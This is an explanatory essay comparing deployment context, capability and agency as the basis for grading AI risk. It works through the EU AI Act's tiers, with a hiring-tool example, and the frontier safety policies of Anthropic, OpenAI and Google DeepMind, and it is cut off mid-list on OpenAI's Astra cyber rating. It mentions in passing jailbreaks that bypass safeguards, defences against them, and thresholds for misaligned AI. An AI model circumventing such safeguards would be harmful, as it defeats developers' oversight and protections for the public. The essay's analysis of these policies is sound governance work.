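# Use, Capability or Agency: Which Variable Should Grade AI Risk

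## What it means to grade AI risk by one main variable

Laws and company policies on artificial intelligence (AI) usually sort systems into grades of risk and attach stricter duties to the higher grades, so the property that decides the grade affects which duties apply to a system. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, sorts mainly by what people use a system for. The safety policies of leading AI companies sort by what a model can do. Some researchers propose sorting by agency, roughly how far a system acts on its own.

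Grading by use, capability or agency gives different results when one model does several jobs. Suppose an advertising firm uses a language model to draft adverts, from which a copywriter picks. A welfare office uses the same model to rank benefit claims by how suspicious they look, and caseworkers start at the top of the list. A software company gives it a login to the company's servers and lets it write and run code. Grading by capability gives all three systems the same grade. Grading by use probably puts the welfare office's system highest, because claimants may lose the money they live on. Grading by agency puts the software company's system highest, because nobody checks the model's output before it affects the servers.

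In AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for looking beyond the model. Their main example is the phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. The text is ordinary, and the harm lies in the page behind the link, which isn't part of the model's input, so a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. They allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, and think the argument is weaker for accidents than for misuse. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects to the blanket claim, arguing that some safety measures make sense inside the model and others in the surrounding system or at the point of use. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, but neither settles where a rule should start.

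### Risk, and why rules use grades

The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be (European Commission, *Article 3*). *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) illustrates where the line between acceptable and unacceptable risk might run. For a fairly insignificant harm, an 85% chance might be acceptable and a 95% chance unacceptable. For a serious harm, the line might fall between 1% and 5%.

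For one cutoff on probability times severity to give all four verdicts, the serious harm must count for more than 17 times the minor one (0.85 divided by 0.05) and less than 95 times (0.95 divided by 0.01). No measurement supplies that ratio, so someone has to choose it. Caputo and colleagues noted in 2025 that, for the most advanced systems, the companies that build them largely made that choice.

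Regulators would need no other variable if they could work out the likelihood and severity of harm for every system, but mostly they cannot. Caputo and colleagues think numerical estimates are feasible for cyberattacks, where incident reports give a baseline, but much harder for a loss of control over AI, whose outcomes vary enormously, or for damage to fundamental rights. Grades avoid this problem by fixing duties in advance, so whoever builds or runs a system in a given grade must take certain steps whether or not it has hurt anyone yet. *Risk levels*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists spam filters and computer games among the applications at the bottom of the scale, which carry minimal duties or none.

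A grade therefore rests on a proxy, a property that officials or developers can check and that correlates with risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that law routinely uses proxies and that this is not in itself an objection. Speed limits, for example, use speed as a proxy for dangerous driving. The disagreement is over which proxy is good enough for grading AI risk.

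### The three variables

Deployment context means where, on whom, for what purpose and at what scale people use a system. It can change overnight while the software stays the same. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) divides the "context of use" into the physical or digital environment in which a system is active and the social role it has there. For the welfare office, the environment is a set of claimants' records and the role is something like a fraud screener's. The EU AI Act relies on a narrower notion, "intended purpose", which is the use that the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) states in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Actual use can differ from the stated use, and the Act calls some of these differences "reasonably foreseeable misuse".

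Capability is what a model can do when testers prompt it to do its best. It is a property of the model, so the model keeps it when it is used by the software company instead of the advertising firm. But a capability score applies to a model under particular test conditions. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, which did better on many tasks the more computing time it had to work on a question. They also stress "scaffolding", the software that connects a model to other models and tools.

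Capability is also not the same as risk. A model may be able to help with a dangerous pathogen even if nobody with a laboratory ever asks it to. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish the two in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* and note that what OpenAI had called "risk thresholds" were capability thresholds under the paper's definitions.

Agency is the degree to which a system pursues goals over many steps and affects the world without instructions on how to do so and without a human in between. The definition follows Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, who name four characteristics that raise a system's agency, especially in combination:

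- underspecification: the system can reach a goal although nobody has spelled out how;
- directness of impact: its actions take effect without a human stepping in;
- goal-directedness: it behaves as if its makers had designed or trained it to achieve some quantifiable objective;
- long-term planning: its decisions depend on one another over time, or it makes predictions far ahead.

For example, a person who uses a search engine for a literature review types the queries, reads the papers, follows up the references and writes the text. A more agentic system does all of these steps once it is given the topic.

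Agency is a property of the whole running system, including its tools, permissions, memory and human checks. The model that drafts adverts has almost no agency in that job, but the system around it gains a good deal once an engineer adds a login. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) places this change at deployment, when a model is connected to real tools, sessions and users, and the scope of its permissions determines how much damage an error can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, similarly distinguishes AI agents from earlier generative models by their ability to act and directly affect the systems they connect to.

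| Setting | Deployment context | Capability | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting adverts | Low stakes | Same model, same ability | Low |
| Ranking benefit claims | High stakes for claimants | Same model, same ability | Low, if caseworkers really decide |
| Running code on servers | Depends on what the servers hold | Same model, same ability | High |

Writers define these categories differently. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) separates how a system is made, what people use it for and what it can do, and counts the ability to make decisions without human involvement as a capability. Under the definitions above, that ability is a matter of agency, because whether the same model has it depends on whether a caseworker must sign off on its decisions.

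### Agency, autonomy and moral agency

Autonomy, the degree to which a system operates without human direction or approval, is one component of agency. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) list it alongside efficacy (the power to affect the surroundings), goal complexity and generality. These components can vary separately. Many factory robots work for long periods without an operator but affect only the product in front of them, and Chan and colleagues call them autonomous but say they lack agency. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes the opposite case, in which one agent can have more agency than another but less autonomy. Changing an environment through tools counts towards agency, while stopping to seek approval reduces autonomy.

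Autonomy, meaning independence from the user, is also distinct in principle from capability, meaning performance on tests. But *Defining AI Agents* (2026) observes that in practice most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. A model may therefore score high on autonomy only because it is good at hard tasks, whether or not anyone is supervising it.

None of this implies that a system is conscious or morally responsible. Philosophers who discuss agency are concerned with intention and the mental causes of action, as *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) explains, whereas "agentic AI" is a technical label. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that a robot can cross a room and pursue complex goals there without anything like a person's beliefs about the room. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, grant a low degree of agency even to a robotic vacuum cleaner. Fourie (2026),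 in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, separates legal from moral agency, so one can discuss an AI system as a legal agent without assuming that it is a moral one.

Some critics call AI agency a myth that hides the people who build these systems. Chan and colleagues share this worry but argue against ruling out AI agency from the start, because people who do so will not notice when they are giving up their own agency. They insist that humans remain responsible either way. A high agency score would therefore put duties on a developer or an operator, never on the software.

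### What "primary" means

The primary variable sets the initial grade, and other properties can only adjust it. If use is primary, an official would start the welfare office's system in a high grade because it affects people's income, and might then lighten the duties because a caseworker decides each claim. If agency is primary, the system would start in a low grade, and any increase would have to come from its use. The order matters even when the facts are the same, because the first check determines which systems regulators examine closely, and they have little time for the rest.

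Other fields work this way. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) cites the US Environmental Protection Agency, which begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether contaminants exceed a certain concentration and does a thorough study only if they do.

A rule can also have no main variable. Schuett prefers to combine elements, as in a rule for facial recognition systems that are used in law enforcement and rely on a particular training technique. A system must meet every condition to be covered, and no condition takes priority. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead start from the developer, for instance from its yearly spending on AI research, but only for the most advanced AI. They leave aside narrow systems, such as those that process insurance claims.

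*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) raises a more basic doubt. It argues that how much capability, autonomy and access each matter depends on how the harm arises, and that people can do severe harm with systems that have little autonomy. If so, any single main variable will misgrade some systems, and it is useful to compare variables by which systems they misgrade and how badly.

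### Four tests for a variable

Heim and Koessler defend training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, as a first filter for general-purpose models. The features they list in its favour include most of the criteria needed to judge any candidate variable.

The variable should track harm, so that systems with a higher score do more harm on average. Training compute does this only loosely, because it correlates with a model's training error, error with capability, and capability with risk, each imperfectly. Evidence on the three main variables is still thin, but *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), a study of AI agents in small firms, found that the choice of model mattered far less than a configuration decision the firm had probably not made consciously. This supports grading everyday business use by context and agency rather than capability. It has little bearing on catastrophic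 misuse, where the model's ability may well be what limits the harm.

The variable must also be measurable before release at an affordable cost, because that is when duties to test or secure a system are most useful. Heim and Koessler reject the number of users as an early filter because nobody knows it before launch.

The variables also differ in how easily developers can game them. A developer may be able to lower a model's score on a particular benchmark without making the model much less capable, whereas cutting training compute usually does reduce capability. But developers can game compute thresholds too. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the compute used to generate artificial training data, and they expect companies to exploit ambiguities like this to stay just under a threshold. Gaming seems easier still for a provider that writes its own statement of intended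 purpose.

Finally, the variable should help identify the right safeguard. The welfare office's system needs bias checks and a route of appeal, the code-running system needs narrower permissions, and a model that could help design a pathogen needs protection against theft. A grade that lumps these systems together may measure the size of the risk correctly without showing how to reduce it. Heim and Koessler accordingly want rules on applications, as well as on models, to address discrimination in hiring, education and public services. They add that a crude proxy should trigger only light, provisional duties, such as notifying a regulator.

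It is hard for one variable to do well on all four criteria. Heim and Koessler expect that variables closer to risk will often be harder to measure. Estimates of risk itself would track harm best, but they are among the hardest to produce.

### Under-grading and over-grading

A rule can under-grade a harmful system or over-grade a harmless one. Lawyers call such rules under-inclusive and over-inclusive. Schuett traces the objection to over-inclusive rules to the principle of proportionality, and the objection to under-inclusive ones to the need for a law to achieve its aim. Industrial robots and vending machines can both move physical objects, so a rule based on this ability alone would over-grade the vending machine. A rule that covered only systems that achieve their goals would miss a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians.

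A single measure can miss capable models and also catch unremarkable ones. SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, set its threshold at 10^26 training operations. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that it almost certainly fell below the threshold. As computing costs fell, more and more unremarkable models would have crossed the threshold, so a late amendment added the condition that training cost at least $100 million.

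Under-grading harms claimants and others affected by a system, while over-grading costs developers money and keeps useful systems from people who would have benefited from them. One outcome is not enough to show that a grade was wrong. A system with a 5% chance of causing serious harm will cause none nineteen times in twenty, so the absence of such harm does not show that a high grade was a mistake. A stricter cutoff catches more harmful systems but also more harmless ones, so reducing both errors at once takes better measurement or a better variable.

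## Grading by use: the risk tiers of the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, the company that puts an AI system on the market grades it by answering a series of questions, mostly about what the system is for. The answers determine which of four tiers apply. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview of the law, labels these tiers unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or no risk. The tiers can overlap, since a high-risk system may also be subject to the transparency duties of the limited tier. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current wording.

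The Act's risk tiers apply only to software that meets its legal definition of an AI system. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and those developed solely for scientific research. The military exclusion reflects the division of powers between the EU and its member states, not a judgment about how dangerous such systems are.

### Banned practices

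The provider starts with Article 5, which now bans ten practices outright. They include manipulating people in ways likely to cause significant harm, exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or social and economic circumstances, and building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet. Article 5 also bans social scoring, meaning rating people on their behaviour or personality over time and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did. The two newest bans, in force since 2 December 2026, concern sexual images of real people without their consent and child sexual abuse material.

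Several entries ban a technique only in combination with a purpose or a place. Nobody may use AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction is based solely on profiling or personality traits. A police system that bases its prediction on more than profiling is high-risk instead. Software that infers emotions from people's faces is illegal in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A shop could legally use the same software on its customers, but the system would be high-risk and subject to conditions, because the Act lists emotion recognition among its high-risk uses.

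### Two routes to high risk

The product route to the high-risk tier covers AI in goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices, which are already regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I to the Act. The AI must be the product itself or a safety component of it, and the product must need an assessment by an outside body before sale. In a lift, software that stops the doors from closing on a passenger has a safety function, while software that only shortens waiting times does not. Since July 2026 the Act has stated that performance optimisation and convenience features are not safety components. But such software still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health or safety. This is one of the few points where the grade depends on what happens when a system fails, regardless of what the provider meant it to do.

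For some products in Annex I, including cars and aircraft, hardly any of the Act applies directly, and equivalent requirements are to go into each sector's own rules. The 2026 amendments moved machinery into this group.

The other route to high-risk status is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. A system must match a listed use, not just belong to one of the areas. A program that draws up a school's timetable, for example, matches none of the four education uses, which concern admission, the marking of students' work, the level of schooling a person can get, and cheating in tests. Some entries also exclude closely related uses. Credit scoring is listed, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. Remote identification of people by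 their faces is listed, but the entry doesn't cover checks that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be.

### Intended purpose

Both routes depend on the intended purpose, which the provider defines in its own documents. In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the European Commission tries to stop providers from wording those documents to avoid the high-risk tier. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service does not help a provider whose examples or marketing promote them. If a provider presents a general-purpose assistant as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the assistant's intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable given what the system can do.

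Under that last condition, the Commission would treat what a general-purpose system can do as evidence of what it is for, so use and capability are no longer fully separate variables. The guidelines are still a draft. The Commission published them on 19 May 2026 and plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a newsletter on the Act. Even the final version will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

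The purpose can also change after the sale. Suppose an employer buys a writing assistant whose provider has clearly excluded its use in recruitment, then sets it up to rank job applicants. Under Article 25, the employer takes on the duties of a provider because its change of purpose made the system high-risk. The original provider does not have to cooperate or hand over its documentation, because it excluded such uses. The employer could therefore have to produce technical documentation for software whose workings it cannot inspect.

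### The exemption for minor roles, and why profiling cancels it

Some systems on the Annex III list contribute very little to the decisions around them. Article 6(3) takes a system out of the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it does not materially influence a decision. The exemption applies if the provider intends the system to do one of the following:

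- perform a narrow procedural task, such as putting documents into a common format;
- improve the result of work that a human has already finished, such as the wording of a letter;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews the result;
- do preparatory work for an assessment on the list, such as translating a certificate.

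The provider makes this judgement itself. It has to write down its reasoning before the system goes on sale, show it to the authorities on request, and enter the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendments reduced the information required for the database but kept the duty to register.

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of these conditions. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which covers automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, health, reliability or behaviour. Article 6 gives no reason for the rule, but one can be inferred from the exemption, whose four conditions describe help that leaves the judgement to a human. A profile is already a judgement about a person, and a recruiter who has seen an applicant's score can hardly ignore it. The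 rule also means that officials don't have to establish how far a score swayed a recruiter, which they could rarely do from outside. However, it grades some systems too high, because a provider cannot escape the high-risk tier by showing that its profiles are harmless.

Having a human make the final decision does not lower the grade either. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission's draft treats human involvement as irrelevant to classification because it cannot change a system's purpose or area of use. Human oversight is instead one of the requirements for high-risk systems. If risk were graded by agency, a required human sign-off would count toward a lower grade because it reduces the system's agency.

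### Transparency duties and the remaining systems

Article 50 adds duties to inform people, whether or not a system is high-risk. Providers of chatbots must make sure users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that machines can detect. Organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose them, and those that use emotion recognition, where it is legal, must tell the people exposed to it.

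The Act places almost no duties on the providers and users of systems that match none of these descriptions. They are supposed to help their staff learn about AI, and may sign voluntary codes of conduct. General-purpose AI models, as distinct from the systems built on them, fall under separate rules that depend on capability.

### Classifying a hiring tool

Suppose a company sells a program for filling warehouse jobs. The program reads each application, predicts the applicant's performance from their work history, and shows recruiters a ranked list. The recruiters decide whom to interview.

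The program learned to make its predictions from data on past hires, so it presumably meets the definition of an AI system. Article 5 does not ban it as it stands. It would probably be banned if the company added a video interview that read applicants' emotions from their faces, since the ban on inferring emotions in the workplace plausibly covers recruitment. Scoring applicants on years of their social media posts might also be illegal, as social scoring.

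The list route applies to the program, because point 4(a) of Annex III covers recruitment, including filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The European Commission's overview gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. The product route does not apply, because the program is not part of a lift, a toy or any other product in Annex I.

The company might then claim the exemption, on the grounds that a recruiter makes the decision and the ranking is only preparatory. The profiling rule defeats this argument, because predicting someone's performance at work from their personal data is a clear case of profiling. Even without the rule, the argument would be weak, because a recruiter with 300 applications and ten interview slots is unlikely to read to the bottom of the list. A program that only copied dates and qualifications from CVs into a standard form would have a much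 better claim to the exemption, as a narrow procedural task.

The ranking program does not communicate with applicants, so it does not have to identify itself as AI. If the company added a chatbot to answer applicants' questions, that requirement would apply in addition to the others.

The program is therefore high-risk. The company must manage the program's risks throughout its life, examine the training data for bias, write technical documentation, provide for human oversight and register the program in the EU database. The company must also confirm that the program meets the requirements, but no outside body has to inspect a hiring tool before sale.

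### The Digital Omnibus and the new dates

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 and those for products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

| Category | What puts a system there | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
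| Banned practices | Matches an entry in Article 5 | 2 February 2025; the two newest bans, 2 December 2026 |
| Transparency duties | Interacts with people, generates content, or recognises emotions or biometric categories | 2 August 2026; marking of output by generative systems already on sale, 2 December 2026 |
| High risk, listed uses | Matches a use in Annex III, with no exemption | 2 December 2027 |
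| High risk, products | Is, or is a safety component of, a regulated product that needs outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Everything else | Matches none of the above | Almost no duties |

Sources disagree about when the Omnibus was adopted. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026, gives 29 May 2026. The Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, records Parliament's position on 16 June, the Council's decision on 29 June and the signature on 8 July. The regulation appeared there on 24 July and took effect three days later. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on the June vote, reports 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions.

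Lawmakers postponed the duties mainly because the technical standards for meeting them and the national authorities meant to enforce them were not ready on time. The Omnibus kept the principle of grading by use and did not change the list in Annex III.

The delay lets more systems avoid the high-risk requirements, because those requirements do not automatically apply to systems already on the market when they take effect. If the warehouse program goes on sale in November 2027, the company can keep selling it after December without meeting the requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design is unchanged. A private employer, however, could use an unchanged hiring tool for years after the requirements take effect without it meeting them.

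### The case for grading by use

How much harm a model's errors cause depends on where it is used. Suppose a language model gets one summary in fifty badly wrong. This is a nuisance if it is summarising office email, but if immigration officials use it to summarise the testimony of asylum seekers, the same error rate could send people back to danger. A grade based only on the model would be the same for both uses, so it would be either too high for the email or too low for the testimony.

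When the Commission considers adding a use to Annex III, Article 7 requires it to consider whether people can opt out of the outcome, whether they are in a weak position relative to whoever runs the system, how easily someone can reverse the outcome, and what redress the law already offers. Many of these facts cannot come from testing a model. For example, a job applicant screened out by one employer's software can apply elsewhere, but someone wrongly denied a residence permit usually cannot. Article 7 also includes the system's autonomy and whether a human can override it, so agency does play a part in the Act, but as one consideration among many in deciding which uses to list.

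Grading by use also lets the law match duties to the right at stake. Providers of high-risk systems must use training data suited to the setting where the system will operate and test the system with measures suited to its purpose. A useful measure for the warehouse program might be how often it ranks women below equally qualified men, and for the lift doors, how often the software misses a hand. The grade is also fairly stable when the technology changes. If the company replaces the model behind its warehouse program with a newer one, the program stays in the same tier.

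Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety is not a property of a model, and conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, at the points where people try to put its output to harmful use. Their main example is phishing emails, which can be stopped by the filters that scan incoming mail. The same reasoning applies to hiring. The employer knows whether recruiters ever look past the first ten names and whether rejected applicants can ask for a second look, and can change both practices. The model lacks this information, so deployment may be the best place to govern the risk.

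This only partly supports the Act, which bases the grade largely on what a provider states before sale rather than on how the system is used in deployment. A grade based on intended purpose would miss most phishing, because criminals can use a writing assistant that its provider meant for ordinary letters. Grading by use therefore works much better for openly declared uses, such as hiring and credit, than for deliberate misuse.

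### Over-grading and an ageing list

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo considers the Omnibus changes mostly cosmetic and thinks the EU has only given itself more time.

The structure of Annex III partly supports this criticism. The list takes no account of how many people a system affects or how well it works. A program that ranks forty applicants for a summer job gets the same grade as one that screens half a million people a year, although the expected harm is surely very different. The Act lets small companies use simplified documentation and scale their quality management to their size. But this relief depends on the size of the provider, so a large company with a trivial hiring tool gets none of it.

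The Omnibus says that compliance has been a heavier burden than expected, but attributes this to delays in the standards and authorities. Raposo attributes it to the duties themselves. If companies still find the burden excessive once they have all the standards, Raposo's case will be much stronger. The European Parliament's research service reports that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that only one standard had appeared by October 2026. Nobody has yet had to comply with the high-risk duties, so there is little evidence of what they cost or what harm they prevent.

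Another worry is that a fixed list covers only the uses its drafters had in mind. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before chatbots were in general use. But the Commission can amend the list, which is a good answer for new uses within the eight areas. It must review the list every year, and it can add a use on its own initiative if the risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. It can also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, or widen the exemption, provided that the overall level of protection does not fall. That condition probably makes under-grading easier to correct than over-grading.

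The reply is weaker for harms outside the eight areas, such as those from social media feeds. The Commission cannot add an area by itself, so covering these harms would take a new law. That need not take long. The Omnibus went from proposal to publication in about eight months, though an approaching deadline gave lawmakers an unusual reason to hurry. By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, the Commission must report on whether the Act needs new areas.

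## Grading by capability: thresholds in frontier safety policies

A general-purpose AI model has no single use to grade, and its developer must decide how to protect it before knowing who will use it. Leading AI companies therefore grade their most advanced models, often called frontier models, by what the models can do, and publish the rules in frontier safety policies.

### If-then commitments

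In an if-then commitment, a developer names an ability that would make some severe harm much more likely, tests its models for that ability, and promises particular safeguards if a model has it. For example, a model needs no special protection against people who want to build a biological weapon until it can help them do so. The developer must then block requests for that help and make the model harder to steal.

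Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research organisation GovAI. The company wanted rules for risks that did not exist yet. Language models were then essentially chat interfaces, but they can now browse the web, run code and operate computers (Anthropic, 2026).

The tests have to come early enough for the developer to prepare. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold safety margin between current models and a threshold. The company dropped the figure in October 2024 because testing methods were not good enough to determine how large the margin should be. It also began to allow six months of improvements between full assessments, up from three, but required an assessment sooner if "effective compute" (computing power combined with the efficiency of the algorithms) had grown fourfold.

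### One threshold from definition to safeguards

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in force since 8 July 2026. Its first threshold concerns "non-novel" chemical and biological weapons, meaning kinds that already exist. A model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and deploy it. The weapon must also have serious potential for catastrophic damage.

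A model that explains to a student how a toxin works, as a textbook would, is below this threshold. Anthropic has a separate threshold for novel weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. Both thresholds depend on how much difference the model makes to a certain kind of person, an effect researchers call "uplift". They therefore assume a type of user, but they don't depend on who the actual users are or what they say they want.

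Since October 2024, Anthropic has looked for a positive argument that a model is far enough below the capability threshold, rather than fixing in advance which tests determine whether the model has reached it. In May 2025, when test results were ambiguous, it applied the safeguards for the first time, as a precaution.

Anthropic calls this package of safeguards AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Separate programs called classifiers screen requests and answers and block dangerous content, though trusted users can get exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders to report "jailbreaks" (prompts that bypass the safeguards), has its own testers look for them, and monitors for signs that attackers are using them. Security controls protect the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that anyone would need to run a copy.

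Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt a standard of argument instead of a list of controls. Under this standard, a developer should be able to show that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its products or stealing its model weights. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself but does not guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting.

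Even under a capability policy, choosing safeguards requires a judgement about how people would get access to the model. In May 2025 Anthropic decided that ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. It reasoned that the main danger was large numbers of people using the model without safeguards, and that this was more likely to result from a jailbreak that works on almost any request than from theft. That seems reasonable, but no test of the model's abilities could have established it.

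### How the three companies' policies differ

OpenAI's policy is the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025; revision announced August 2026 | 3, September 2025 |
| Thresholds | One or more per area | "High" and "Critical" | "Critical Capability Levels" |
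| Areas | Known and novel chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment |
| Effect of crossing one | Anthropic's own planned safeguards, and a more demanding standard it recommends to all developers | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Stronger security, and a case that the remaining risk is acceptable before release |

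The same model can therefore get different grades from different companies. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so a model that OpenAI would rate Critical for its hacking skills would not cross an Anthropic threshold because of those skills alone. Of the three companies, only Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation.

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had four levels, and the second kept only the top two, High and Critical. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary, Zvi Mowshowitz regrets the change because the lower levels helped people compare models. Those levels probably made little practical difference, since OpenAI could release a model rated Medium. Under the second *Preparedness Framework*, a model rated High must have safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, while one rated Critical must have them during development, even if OpenAI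 has no plans to release it.

OpenAI is now revising the framework as models approach thresholds that it wrote mostly in 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In late September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It was still working on a framework to codify this requirement. If OpenAI adopts it, even models below the Critical level would face a check during training.

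Anthropic has had particular trouble with its threshold for automated research, which it concedes has been difficult to put into workable terms. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold a year, so together they grow ninefold. Doubling the speed means fitting two such years into one, for 81-fold growth (9 × 9). In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not crossed if progress is steady or slowing overall, even if it would have been far slower without AI.

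All three companies leave themselves some room to respond to rivals. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic has gone further and reorganised its whole policy around how to respond to rivals.

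### Why Anthropic separated its own plans from its advice to the industry

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opens with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards keep the risk at an acceptable level. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment with two sets of measures. The first set is what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do. The second is what it thinks every frontier developer would have to do to keep the risk low, but it does not promise to take these measures alone.

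Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If a careful developer stops while others continue with weak protections, the others determine how fast the field moves, and the careful developer can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The company says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

It also gives three reasons why the old approach was becoming unworkable. Ambiguous test results had made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had moved slowly, and US politics had turned against regulation. Some of the safeguards for very capable models may also be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cites a report on protecting model weights by the research organisation RAND, which judged that its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, was "currently not possible".

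The collective action argument has some outside support. In 2025, the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced models, found that open models, whose weights anyone can download, were 6 to 10 months behind the best models. It later measured smaller gaps, but it cautions that these results may not predict how soon open models will match the latest jumps in ability. If they do catch up, one developer's safeguards only delay access to a dangerous ability.

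Anthropic still makes some conditional promises. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have good safeguards, it will match those safeguards or wait. Neither promise covers a close race in which some companies are careful and others are not, which is arguably the most likely situation. For that situation, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing.

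The new version requires more disclosure. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, describing its models' abilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk. Outside experts must review the report if it covers highly capable models and leaves out important information. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that the company will publicly grade itself on, though the goals are not firm commitments.

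*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal defence of the change, notes that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had said it might if other developers made no similar commitments. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain commitments it won't follow, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. GovAI also notes that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. The thresholds still identify dangerous models, but it is now less certain what Anthropic will do about the most dangerous ones.

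### OpenAI's first "Critical" rating

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a model it was developing, called Astra. On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it concluded that Astra had reached the threshold, the first of its models to do so. Either of two abilities is enough:

- finding unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, and turning them into working attacks, without human help;
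- devising and carrying out new kinds of attack from start to finish against well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

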